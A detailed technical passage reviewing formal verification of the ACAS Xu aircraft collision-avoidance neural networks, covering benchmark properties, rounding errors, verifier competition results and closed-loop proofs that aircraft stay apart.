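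The verbal descriptions make some properties sound broader than they are. Katz and colleagues describe φ₆ as requiring the network to advise clear of conflict if the intruder is sufficiently far away. The formal version covers only intruders at least 40 degrees off the nose whose heading is within 0.005 radians of the opposite of the ownship's, which is less than 0.1% of possible relative headings. φ₁ limits the score of clear of conflict but not the other four scores, so a network could satisfy it and still advise a turn.

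Several of the proved properties also have little to do with avoiding a collision. In φ₃ the two aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 ft per second or more from at most 1,800 ft away, so they pass in less than a second. Even a strong turn would move the ownship only about 20 ft sideways in that time. In φ₅ the intruder is 250 to 400 ft away, already within the 500 ft horizontal threshold for an NMAC. φ₄ is more relevant to avoiding a collision, since the ownship takes roughly 3 to 9 seconds to catch up with the slower aircraft.

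All ten properties are open-loop, so proving them does not show that the aircraft stay apart. Katz and colleagues proposed proving closed-loop safety by combining Reluplex with a method that other researchers had used to find regions in which no collision can occur under a table-based ACAS X controller.

### The violations and the timeout

φ₂ failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested. In each case Reluplex reported an input with a slow intruder more than ten miles away for which clear of conflict had the worst of the five scores. Katz and colleagues later decided that this was acceptable. The networks strongly favour the advisory already in force, they explain, so they may continue a turn even when the intruder is far away.

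This explains why clear of conflict might not be the best advisory, but it does not fully explain why it should be the worst, behind even a turn in the opposite direction. Looking up the same states in the table could settle the matter, but the paper reports no such comparison for φ₂. The researchers expected φ₂ to hold, and when it did not, they changed their view of the property rather than the networks, which also shows how hard it is to write down the right property.

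Property φ₈ covers an intruder behind and to the right, flying in nearly the same direction, with a weak left turn in force and 100 seconds until vertical separation is lost. Reluplex found an input for which the network advised neither continuing the weak left turn nor ending the alert. The table gave different advice for that input, and simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy. The team planned to correct it by retraining the network.

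This was probably the most useful result for the developers, because it gave them a specific input at which the network disagrees with the table. It does not show how common such inputs are. Proofs of the other properties also do not show that the network agrees with the table, since two sets of scores can satisfy the same property and still lead to different turns.

The timeout on φ₇ is easier to understand. The property applies to every distance, bearing, heading and speed that the network accepts, so the input bounds do little to narrow the program's search. ReluVal, the verifier introduced in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), later finished this check in about two and a half hours.

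### Small changes to the input

Katz and colleagues also tested whether a small change in the input can change the advisory. They call a network δ-locally-robust at an input if the best advisory stays the same when each input variable changes by at most δ. They picked five arbitrary inputs to one network and tried five values of δ. The table gives the result and the time in seconds.

| | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.075 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.025 | δ = 0.01 |
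|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | Violated, 135 | Violated, 239 | Violated, 24 | Proved, 609 | Proved, 57 |
| Input 2 | Proved, 5,880 | Proved, 1,167 | Proved, 285 | Proved, 57 | Proved, 5 |
| Input 3 | Proved, 863 | Proved, 436 | Proved, 99 | Proved, 53 | Proved, 1 |
| Input 4 | Violated, 2 | Violated, 977 | Violated, 1,168 | Proved, 656 | Proved, 7 |
| Input 5 | Proved, 14,560 | Proved, 4,344 | Proved, 1,331 | Proved, 221 | Proved, 6 |

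Proofs take much longer as the region grows. For input 5, increasing δ tenfold raises the time from 6 seconds to 4 hours. A developer can narrow down the largest safe δ by repeating the test with different values. For input 4, it lies between 0.025 and 0.05.

A violation of robustness is not necessarily a fault, because every collision-avoidance policy has boundaries where the right advisory changes, such as from clear of conflict to a weak turn. An input close to a boundary cannot be robust. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote that engineers would have to set an acceptable threshold for each input separately.

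They also defined a global version, which covers all inputs. Checking it involves giving two copies of the network slightly different inputs and determining whether any of their scores can differ by more than a set amount. This doubles the number of ReLU units, and the search is no longer restricted to a small region. They were able to prove the global version only for small networks, not for the ACAS Xu networks.

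### Rounding errors

All of these results depend on the program's arithmetic. SMT solvers normally calculate with exact fractions, but this is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every number to a fixed number of digits. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors can add up over millions of pivots.

After every 5,000 pivots, Reluplex substitutes its current values into the original equations and measures how far they are from balancing. If the total error exceeds 10⁻⁶, it rebuilds its working equations from the originals in a much shorter series of pivots. Most experiments needed no more than two rebuilds. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this check increases confidence in the results but "does not guarantee soundness", so Reluplex could still report a proof of something false.

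At least two of Reluplex's published results were wrong. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* used ReluVal, which rounds every interval outward so that its calculated range always contains the true one. It found that two of the 35 networks reported as violating φ₂ do not violate it, which leaves 33 violations. The two are the network for a strong left turn with τ = 1 and the one for a strong right turn with τ = 5. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) attributes the false reports to a rounding bug in Reluplex.

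Both errors were false alarms, which are easy to detect because anyone can run the network on the reported input and look at the scores. A false proof would be more dangerous and harder to notice, since it comes with no input to test. Katz and colleagues therefore planned either to repeat the final calculations in exact arithmetic or to have Reluplex produce proofs that a separate program could check.

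Even if the verifier used exact arithmetic, its proof would be about real numbers and might not hold for software on an aircraft, which rounds at every layer. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this is a practical problem. They took a network that a verifier had declared robust and searched efficiently for inputs that disproved the verifier's claim.

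## How the networks became a standard test problem

Reluplex gave other researchers a set of networks, ten properties and published running times to compare against. The network files were public, and other programmers converted them to common software formats. Each network had five inputs and 300 hidden units, which made it small enough for a new program to attempt, but the general-purpose solvers that Katz and colleagues tried had mostly failed on these networks. The subject probably helped too, since the risk of an aircraft collision is a more convincing reason to verify a network than the risk of misreading a handwritten digit.

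The networks later became part of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers that began in 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 13 tools, all of which attempted the ACAS Xu networks.

### From days to seconds

ReluVal, released in 2018, was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, according to its developers. In 2019 Katz and others released Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Later tools include nnenum, from Stony Brook University, and α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN), from a team led by the University of Illinois. α,β-CROWN won the competition in 2025 and 2026.

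The table compares the average time per network to prove two properties, φ₁ and φ₃. φ₁ limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant, and φ₃ requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is close ahead. The 2026 times exclude each tool's startup time.

| | Reluplex, 2017 | nnenum, 2026 | α,β-CROWN, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | 9,622 s | 11 s | about 2 s |
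| φ₃ | 670 s | 0.4 s | about 1 s |

The newer tools also proved φ₁ on the four networks where Reluplex had run out of time. Part of the gain comes from hardware, because nnenum ran on a server with 64 virtual processors and α,β-CROWN used a graphics processor. But even if 64 processors had made Reluplex 64 times faster, it would have needed about 150 seconds per network for φ₁, or 14 times as long as nnenum.

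### Bounding the outputs and splitting the inputs

Most of the remaining gain comes from two ideas. The first is to calculate bounds on the values in each layer from the bounds on the layer before. For example, the small network from the previous section adds max(0, x) and max(0, −x). If x lies between −1 and 1, each unit gives a value between 0 and 1, so the calculated bounds on the output are 0 and 2. The calculation is quick, but the upper bound is too high. The true maximum is 1, because the two units are never both positive.

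Linear bounds preserve information about how each value depends on the input. For x between −1 and 1, max(0, x) never exceeds the line (x + 1)/2, and max(0, −x) never exceeds the line (−x + 1)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives an upper bound of 1 on the sum. CROWN, the method behind α,β-CROWN, passes such lines through the whole network. The α refers to adjusting the slopes of the lower lines to get the tightest result, and the β refers to including the on/off choices the program makes when it splits on a unit.

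The bounds still become loose in a network with six hidden layers, so the second idea is to divide the input region and analyze each part separately. In the small network, the second unit is off when x is between 0 and 1, so even the simple calculation gives the correct maximum there. A verifier keeps dividing the undecided parts, and a graphics processor can work on many parts at once.

Splitting the input ranges works well for ACAS Xu because the networks have only five inputs. Halving each range gives 2⁵ = 32 parts. A small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range would give 2³⁰⁷² parts, so verifiers for image networks usually split on the hidden units instead. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and hidden units on large ones.

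SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool entered in the 2026 competition, shows how much splitting contributes. It searches for a counterexample and then calculates linear bounds once, without splitting. It proved 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu instances that other tools proved, but it did not prove φ₁ for any of the 45 networks. φ₁ allows every bearing and heading, so its input region is very large.

### The competition and its results

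The benchmark has 186 instances. Properties φ₁ to φ₄ each apply to all 45 networks, as in the Marabou paper, which makes 180 instances. Properties φ₅ to φ₁₀ apply to one network each, which makes the other six. A tool has 116 seconds per instance, which keeps the total within the six-hour limit per benchmark. It earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, with no bonus for speed.

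The table shows how many properties each tool proved and how many violations it found. The 2025 figures come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) and allow a small tolerance for rounding.

| Tool | Proved, 2025 | Violations, 2025 | Proved, 2026 | Violations, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 139 | 47 |
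| PyRAT | 139 | 46 | 139 | 47 |
| Vibecheck | | | 139 | 47 |
| nnenum | 139 | 47 | 139 | 44 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 47 | 139 | 44 |
| CORA | 137 | 46 | 137 | 47 |
| NNV | 71 | 39 | 130 | 47 |
| SobolBox | 118 | 43 | 115 | 42 |
| SuperSimple | | | 54 | 38 |

Three tools solved all 186 instances in each year. One of them, Vibecheck, came second overall in 2026. Two researchers at Stony Brook built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8.

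Other benchmarks in the competition use much larger networks. VGGNet16, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its instances in 2026. Difficulty also depends on factors other than size. The vision transformers in another benchmark have about 70,000 parameters, but α,β-CROWN solved 123 of 200 instances. On a set of image classifiers trained to resist small changes to their inputs, the best tool solved 38 of 60 instances.

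Ladner and colleagues also list the answer to each ACAS Xu instance. If the list follows the order of the properties and networks, the 47 violations divide as follows.

| Property | Violations | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| φ₂ | 34 | Distant intruder, turn in force |
| φ₂ | 5 | Distant intruder, no turn in force |
| φ₃ and φ₄ | 6 | Intruder close ahead, at least 60 s of vertical separation |
| φ₇ and φ₈ | 2 | Large vertical separation |

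Many of these violations are not practical faults. Katz and colleagues had already accepted the violations of φ₂ that occur when a turn is in force. The six violations of φ₃ and φ₄ come from three networks that they had left out of their tests, which cover cases where vertical separation will last at least a minute. Clear of conflict is a reasonable advisory in those cases, although the benchmark counts it as a violation. The list also implies that φ₇, on which Reluplex ran out of time, is false, because the network sometimes outputs a strong turn when no turn is in force and 100 seconds of vertical separation remain.

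The five violations of φ₂ with no turn in force are harder to explain. In these cases the advisory in force is clear of conflict, and the networks still give it the worst score for some distant intruders, so a preference for the advisory in force cannot be the cause. A developer would want to compare those inputs with the table, but in the competition a tool just earns 10 points for each violation it finds.

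### Wrong answers and checkable proofs

According to the ReluVal paper, two of the violations of φ₂ reported by Reluplex were false alarms. The 2026 results agree about the strong-left-turn network with τ = 1, but several tools found a violation in the strong-right-turn network with τ = 5.

Rounding can also make a counterexample ambiguous. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input can violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. They therefore published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepted a violation within 10⁻⁶. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark of image classifiers, Vanderbilt University's verifier NNV came first with 190 proofs when there was no tolerance. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and its score fell to zero.

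In 2026 the organizers checked every counterexample with fixed versions of the software, and the input had to lie exactly within the permitted region. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still received its points, but the result could not be used against another tool's proof, so two tools could give opposite answers and both receive points.

On the ACAS Xu networks, nnenum received one penalty in 2026, ACT received three, and Agate received 46. Agate's developer blamed a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

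The competition can identify a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox samples many inputs and searches for the extreme outputs. Its developer describes its positive results as "high-confidence but unsound", yet the competition counted 115 of them as verified on ACAS Xu in 2026. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. These proofs may all be correct, but the creators of that benchmark had removed most instances with counterexamples and warn that it may not reveal unsound tools.

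A better solution is for the verifier to produce a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, build on a method that does this for verifiers like Reluplex. Suppose that the input of the small network lies between 1 and 2, and that the forbidden outputs are those of at most 0.5. The first unit is on, so its output f₁ equals x. The network's equations are then

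y − f₁ − f₂ = 0 and f₁ − x = 0

and adding them gives y − x − f₂ = 0. But y is at most 0.5, x is at least 1 and f₂ is at least 0, so the left side is at most −0.5 and cannot be zero. The verifier only has to record how many times to add each equation, here once each. The checker repeats the addition and confirms the contradiction, without needing to know how the verifier found it. If the verifier split the problem, the proof is a tree with one such contradiction at the end of every branch.

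These proofs can become very large because the verifier also records every intermediate result, or lemma, that it derives. One such lemma might be that if the output of a ReLU is at most 5, its input is also at most 5. Many lemmas are unnecessary. Isac and colleagues work backwards from each contradiction, keep the lemmas it depends on, and then look for smaller sets that are still sufficient. Their best method reduced the average size of proofs by 37–82%, depending on the benchmark, and the time to check them by 30–88%. Verification took 7–20% longer.

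Such proofs do not cover rounding in the aircraft's own software. VNN-COMP does not yet require them, but its organizers called this a longer-term goal in both 2025 and 2026.

### The value of an unchanging benchmark

The networks have stayed the same since 2017, so results from different years can be compared. NNV, for example, solved 110 instances in 2025 and 177 in 2026. The benchmark also gave developers a common problem for testing bound propagation and splitting, which the leading tools now use on far larger networks. Tool authors still find it useful. A benchmark enters the main part of the competition only if at least half of the participants vote for it, and ACAS Xu was included again in 2026.

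The ACAS Xu benchmark can no longer be used to rank the best tools, because several of them solve every instance. Developers can also tune their tools to these instances, which have been public for years. Konstantin Kaulen, who wrote SuperSimple, suggests treating a benchmark as largely solved once a tool this simple can solve almost all of it. SuperSimple solved only half of ACAS Xu, so by that standard the benchmark still has some value.

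Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University argue that many existing benchmarks are now too easy or too hard to be useful for evaluating modern verifiers. Their program, Relusplitter, rewrites networks, including those for ACAS Xu, so that more units can switch on and off, without changing what the networks compute. Even so, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 Relusplitter instances in 2026.

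A more serious limitation is that nobody maintains the networks as part of an aircraft system. Katz and colleagues planned to correct the violation of φ₈ by retraining, but the benchmark still uses the original networks. Of the 23 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, ACAS Xu is the only one without a named proposer. Another benchmark, cersyve, covers the whole state space, whereas its creators point out that ACAS Xu covers only part of it. Cersyve also includes the motion of the controlled system, which the ACAS Xu properties leave out.

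But researchers still use the networks for new kinds of questions. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates how likely a network is to satisfy a property when its inputs follow a normal distribution. Its program samples inputs to estimate where the property begins to fail, divides the input region into boxes along that boundary, and checks each box with CROWN. The probability of satisfying the property is at least the total probability of the boxes proved safe, and at most 1 minus that of the boxes proved unsafe. The program then divides the most probable undecided box and repeats the process.

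They tested φ₂ on nine of the networks, including one of the five with unexplained violations. For that network, they calculated that the probability of satisfying φ₂ was between 98.5% and 100%, while an older tool, ProbStar, gave 93.4% to 99.7%. Together, the two results mean that 0.3% to 1.5% of inputs violate the property. This estimate is more informative than a single counterexample, but it depends on the assumed distribution, which does not represent how often aircraft meet in these positions.

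The paper also misstates φ₂. Li and colleagues write that the property forbids "clear of conflict" as the best advisory, but the original forbids it as the worst. Under their version, advising "clear of conflict" would count as unsafe when a slow intruder is more than ten miles away. The high probabilities suggest that the experiments used the original property.

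## Attempts to prove that the aircraft stay apart

The ACAS Xu benchmark tests one decision at a time, but a closed-loop proof has to cover the whole encounter, second by second, including the switches between networks. When the aircraft are at equal altitudes, τ stays at 0 and the software switches among five networks, one for each previous advisory. When they are closing vertically, τ counts down and the software can switch among all 45 networks.

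No computer could try every sequence of decisions, since five possible advisories per second allow about 9 × 10⁴¹ sequences in one minute. The proofs therefore work with sets of states. A program starts with all the states in which an encounter can begin and calculates the reachable set, which is the set of states that the aircraft could be in one second later, then two seconds later, and so on. Calculating this set exactly is usually too hard, so most programs calculate a larger set that certainly contains it, known as an over-approximation. If the larger set contains no NMAC, the real system cannot reach one. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the real aircraft may never reach that NMAC.

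### A proof for a simplified system

The ACAS X prototypes were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built two open-source systems modelled on them. HCAS advises turns and VCAS advises climbs and descents. HCAS has the same five advisories as ACAS Xu, but it fixes the ownship's speed at 200 ft/s and the intruder's at 185 ft/s. Its 40 networks therefore need three inputs instead of five. Each has five hidden layers of 25 units, fewer units than the benchmark networks have. The networks give the same best advisory as the HCAS table 97.9% of the time.

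Julian and Kochenderfer divided the intruder's possible positions and headings into 74.1 million cells, with smaller cells close to the ownship. They then used the verifier ReluVal to find which advisories each network could give within each cell. With 40 networks and five advisories, this took 14.8 billion checks and 227 CPU-hours.

The remaining steps require no further analysis of the networks. The program marks every cell as reachable at τ = 80 seconds. For each marked cell and each advisory possible there, it calculates a box containing all the positions and headings that could result one second later, and marks every cell the box touches. It then repeats this for the next second. At each step it also marks the cells at the edge of the sensors' range, because a new intruder could appear there.

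The marked set is larger than the true reachable set because the program treats an advisory that is possible at one point in a cell as possible at every point, and because it rounds the resulting positions outward to whole cells. A turn changes distance and bearing in a complicated way, so using them as inputs would have made the bounds on the next position very loose. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore trained the networks on the intruder's x and y coordinates.

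The proof succeeded, with a guaranteed separation of 1,046 ft. By the time τ reached 0, the cells immediately around the ownship were unmarked. The set of marked cells stopped changing 115 seconds later. Every later step would give the same set, so the result holds for all future time.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) objects that the program checks only at whole seconds and could miss an NMAC in between. In this result, the aircraft approach each other at no more than 385 ft/s, and no moment is more than half a second from a check. The distance between them therefore cannot fall below about 850 ft, which is too far apart for an NMAC.

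The assumptions about motion are a bigger limitation. In the calculation, the intruder flies straight, and the ownship turns at exactly 1.5 degrees per second for a weak turn and 3.5 for a strong one. Even a slight variation in these rates made an NMAC reachable. Julian and Kochenderfer then reduced the penalty for alerting, generated a new table and trained new networks on it. The new networks alerted more often, but the proof held when the turn rate of either aircraft varied by up to 0.2 degrees per second.

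The researchers could not prove safety when the two aircraft flew at equal speeds. They explain that their method cannot guarantee safety if the intruder is at least as fast and agile as the ownship, because such an intruder could chase the ownship into an NMAC.

The method can also identify where the decisions matter. Julian and Kochenderfer found that HCAS could ignore an intruder until the intruder entered a circle of radius 6,800 ft centred 4,800 ft ahead of the ownship, and still avoid an NMAC. With a circle of radius 6,000 ft centred 4,000 ft ahead, the proof failed.

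In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues studied critical states in a much simpler avoidance game, unrelated to the ACAS Xu networks. A state is critical if the ownship can still escape, but only by making the right choice now. A network that chooses correctly in every critical state can never cause a collision, so the team could check single decisions instead of whole flights. Only 185,000 of the game's 23.2 million cells were critical. The network passed in 21,400 of them, and the team found a counterexample in over 90% of the others.

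### Sensor error and pilot delay

Julian and Kochenderfer enlarged each cell to allow for sensor errors in position of up to 5% of the distance to the intruder, then determined which advisories were possible in the enlarged cell. ReluVal took about a hundred times longer with this change, and the proof failed. In many of the enlarged cells, both a strong left and a strong right turn were possible whatever the previous advisory had been, so the calculation could not rule out that the ownship would alternate between them until an NMAC occurred. Julian and Kochenderfer suggested penalizing reversals more heavily or forbidding repeated ones, but did not test either change on HCAS.

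They tested pilot delay only on VCAS, with an intruder in level flight. The pilot could be following any advisory from the previous three seconds, so the program had to track recent advisories as well as positions. It found many reachable NMACs. For example, the intruder may be just above the ownship when VCAS advises a descent, while the pilot is still following an earlier instruction to climb. The ownship passes through the intruder's altitude, VCAS reverses its advice, and the same thing can happen again.

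Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule that keeps the previous advisory in force whenever VCAS would reverse a second time. With this rule, the proof succeeded despite the three-second delay. The network did not change, so the guarantee applies to the network combined with the rule.

### Forward analysis of the benchmark networks

Clavière and colleagues applied a similar forward method to the five benchmark networks for τ = 0. Their program covered every moment between decisions and followed only states that an encounter could reach. The speeds were again constant, at 700 ft/s for the ownship and 600 ft/s for the intruder. The intruder started anywhere on a circle 8,000 ft from the ownship, with any heading that took it into the circle.

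They divided these starting states into 198,764 boxes, and split any box they could not prove safe into eight smaller ones. After about 12 days on a 24-core computer, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the starting states. The share was about 75% when the intruder approached from ahead on the left or right, and between 85% and 100% when it approached from other directions.

The other 9.7% are undecided, but some are probably real NMACs. In a head-on encounter the aircraft meet after about six seconds, and in this model the first turn begins after one second. By the time they meet, a strong turn has moved the ownship only about 480 ft sideways, less than the 500 ft it needs. The networks normally begin to alert at much greater distances, so the short starting distance makes the test harder than a real encounter.

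The proof is difficult partly because boxes describe turning aircraft poorly. If a square region of positions rotates by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has twice the area, and the excess grows with every step. A star set avoids this because it can rotate with the region. It describes the region as a centre plus a combination of direction vectors, with linear limits on how much of each vector to add.

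In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues used star sets to analyse the same five networks in ten encounters on a collision course. They allowed for uncertainty in the starting positions, for example 5,000 ft either way along one axis and 200 ft along the other. Two verifiers, NNV and nnenum, proved all ten encounters safe. In seven of them the intruder came from the side, where the boxes had worked least well. But ten encounters at fixed speeds cover only a small part of the conditions in which the networks should operate.

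### Rounding the inputs

In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) proposed changing the controller to make it easier to check. Before each evaluation, the software rounds the inputs to the nearest point on a fixed grid. The network then has only finitely many possible inputs, and a program can check a property by running the network on all of them. Since the program runs the same software as the aircraft, rounding errors in the arithmetic cannot invalidate the result.

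They tested the idea on networks they had trained on a modified HCAS table. Evaluating a small network on all 860,672 points of the grid took 0.384 seconds. Property φ₉ covers only 60 of these points, and checking it took 0.002 seconds for both the small network and a larger one. ReluVal needed 171 seconds for the larger network.

The disadvantage of rounding is that the network no longer responds smoothly between grid points. Julian and colleagues had attributed the network's lower NMAC rate in the 2016 simulations to that smoothness. A rounded network behaves like a lookup table, although it still takes up much less memory.

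### Searching backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) extended rounding to whole encounters with the 45 benchmark networks. They rounded the relative position, heading and speeds before converting them into the network's inputs. With steps of 500 ft, for example, an offset of 8,200 ft becomes 8,250 ft, the middle of its interval.

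Their program starts with the NMACs and works backwards. For a known turn rate, the positions and velocities *s* of the two aircraft change over one second according to a fixed matrix M:

s(t + 1) = M · s(t), so s(t) = M⁻¹ · s(t + 1)

The program uses the second equation to find where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if a particular advisory was in force. It then runs the rounded networks on those earlier states and keeps only the ones in which a network would have given that advisory. It repeats this until no states remain or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, beyond the range of the networks. If it reaches that distance, it has found a complete path from a normal starting state to an NMAC.

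Working backwards saves computation because the program can skip most encounters, which never come close to an NMAC. To cover the full range of speeds, Bak and Tran divided the NMACs into 1,267,200 sets, which the computer could check independently of one another.

A path found in this way applies to the rounded networks, so the program replays it on the original ones. If the aircraft still collide, the counterexample is real. If they do not, the program searches again with a finer grid. Counterexamples are therefore valid for the original networks, but proofs cover only the rounded ones, which is the reverse of the results for HCAS.

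Bak and Tran made every assumption in the system's favour. In their model, the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. A real system would face worse conditions, so it should at least be safe in these.

### The collisions they found

The program usually found a real counterexample in less than a minute. The paper describes four in detail.

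| Encounter | Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn as soon as the intruder is in range | 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | 58 s |
| Tail chase | 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | 61 s |
| Fast ownship, altitude difference closing | 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | 75 s |
| Slower intruder | 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | 159 s |

In the first encounter, the networks order a weak right turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft still pass within 309 ft of each other. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might solve the problem, but the published positions indicate that there was already enough room. A strong left turn, ordered at the same moment and held, would have kept the aircraft more than 4,000 ft apart.

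The tail chase is more worrying. The intruder approaches from behind on the left. If the ownship flew straight, the two aircraft would pass about 4,250 ft apart. Instead, the networks output a right-turn advisory when the intruder is still ten miles away. Over the next 54 seconds, their advisories turn the ownship almost 90 degrees, into the intruder's path, and the distance falls to 254 ft.

Bak and Tran use this case to criticize the usual measure of a collision-avoidance system, which compares the number of NMACs in simulation with and without the system. A system can score well on this measure even if it causes some collisions, as long as it prevents many more.

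The third encounter shows the effect of switching between networks. The first alert comes at τ = 70, exactly when the software switches from the network for 80 seconds to the one for 60. The change from a weak to a strong right turn also comes at a switch, from the network for 10 seconds to the one for 5. The aircraft end up 498.5 ft apart, so it only just counts as an NMAC.

In the fourth encounter, the intruder's bearing passes from −180 to 180 degrees shortly before the collision. Both bearings are directly behind the ownship, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range. At that moment the advice changes from weak left to strong right, which Bak and Tran consider the likely cause of the collision.

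### Where the networks were safe

Because many of the collisions involved a slow ownship, Bak and Tran restricted its speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. Using a finer grid, the program checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no path to an NMAC. The proof failed for speeds between 950 and 1,000 ft/s, and a further search found the third encounter in the table.

The successful proof has limited practical value because 1,000 ft/s is about 680 miles per hour, faster than an airliner normally flies. The proof also applies only to the rounded networks. It checks for an NMAC only once a second, so two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 2,000 ft/s can cross the NMAC zone in half a second, between two checks.

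Bak and Tran also tested the fixed speeds from the HCAS study, 200 and 185 ft/s. They proved the rounded benchmark networks safe at these speeds in 60.6 seconds on a computer with 128 virtual processors. That is at most about two CPU-hours, compared with 227 for the HCAS proof, although the HCAS proof covers networks without rounding.

### Comparison with simulation

Bak and Tran also tested whether ordinary simulation would have revealed the same problems. They ran batches of random encounters under the same ideal assumptions as in the search, choosing the speeds and directions uniformly from the whole operating range. Each batch had 1.5 million encounters, as many as the 2016 experiment. They ran 100 batches with the aircraft at the same altitude and 100 with the altitude difference closing.

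| | Same altitude | Altitude difference closing |
|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe runs per batch | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in an unsafe run | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship found by backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

When the aircraft are at the same altitude, about one simulation run in 88,000 ends in a collision, so simulation would also have revealed that the networks were unsafe. When the altitude difference is closing, the rate is about one in 21 million, because the aircraft must also be close together exactly when τ reaches 0. In 150 million runs, simulation found none of the collisions with a fast ownship. These rates are not estimates of the risk in real traffic, where very slow and very fast aircraft seldom meet in this way.

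### A closed-loop benchmark

*Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) turned the problem into a benchmark with eight cases. The simplest, T1, varies only the intruder's starting position. T8 varies the position, the heading and both speeds, and Sheikhi and Bak believed existing verifiers could not solve it. Optional variants add sensor noise, imprecise turns, a delay of up to a quarter of a second, or a detailed model of an F-16 fighter.

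The paper also reports one million random simulations of each case. For T8 at the same altitude, it gives a collision rate of 0.0008%, or eight collisions. It also labels the rates as collisions per million, which cannot be right because a million runs cannot produce a fraction of a collision. When the intruder turned constantly instead of flying straight, the number of collisions rose to between 411 and 599, depending on the direction and strength of the turn.

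Because of these collisions, no correct verifier could prove T8 safe as a whole. A verifier could still determine which speeds and positions are safe, and the smaller cases are a way to work towards that.

Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues later combined nnenum with Verse, a tool that calculates how the aircraft move (*Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*). They included noise in the measured position of an intruder that takes no avoiding action. Part of Verse's guarantee is statistical, because it uses simulations to estimate how strongly a small change in the starting state affects the flight path.

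### Whether compression caused the collisions

The title of Bak and Tran's paper calls the compressed system unsafe, and the counterexamples support this, but they do not show that compression made it unsafe. To show this, someone would have to run the original table on the same encounters and find that the aircraft stayed apart. Bak and Tran replayed their counterexamples on the "original" system, by which they meant the networks without rounding. No published study appears to have replayed them on the table.

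The table might well have failed too. It had more NMACs than the network in the 2016 simulations, although those included sensor noise. Its scores minimize an average penalty that also counts alerts, so they do not guarantee safety in every encounter. Encounters between a very slow ownship and a very fast intruder may have had little influence on the design. The jumps at τ = 70 and τ = 7 may also come from the table, which supplied the training data for each value of τ. ACAS Xu also adjusts some scores during flight, which Bak and Tran's simulation omits.

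The fourth encounter is the best candidate for a fault caused by compression. Bearings of −180 and 180 degrees describe the same situation, so dynamic programming should give them the same scores. A network has to learn this from the training data, and may learn it imperfectly. Comparing the network with the table at those two bearings would help to show whether compression caused the fault.

The test would be easy, because the starting states are public and an encounter at the same altitude needs only about one lookup per second. The obstacle was access to the table. Jia and Rinard asked the developers of the networks for the training data and source code, but the developers said they could not provide either for regulatory reasons. In 2026, Boniol and colleagues had access to later ACAS Xu tables and found that several of the Reluplex properties fail there too, but they checked single decisions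 and did not simulate flights.

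## Formal proof applied to the ACAS X table itself

Jia and Rinard could not obtain the table behind the benchmark networks, but a few years earlier researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory had been able to study a table from ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners. The Federal Aviation Administration sponsored their work as part of the system's development, so engineers were still revising the table during the study. Because ACAS Xa advises only climbs and descents, the results do not apply to the horizontal tables of ACAS Xu.

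### Too many states, and some with no way out

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) reports that the Xa table has two parts, with 698,819 and 38,053,125 points. The first covers 101 distances, 187 closing speeds and 37 angles, and the software uses it to estimate how soon the aircraft will be close horizontally. The second holds the scores and covers 45 relative altitudes, 25 climb rates for each aircraft, 33 states of the previous advisory and, judging by its size, 41 values of the estimated time.

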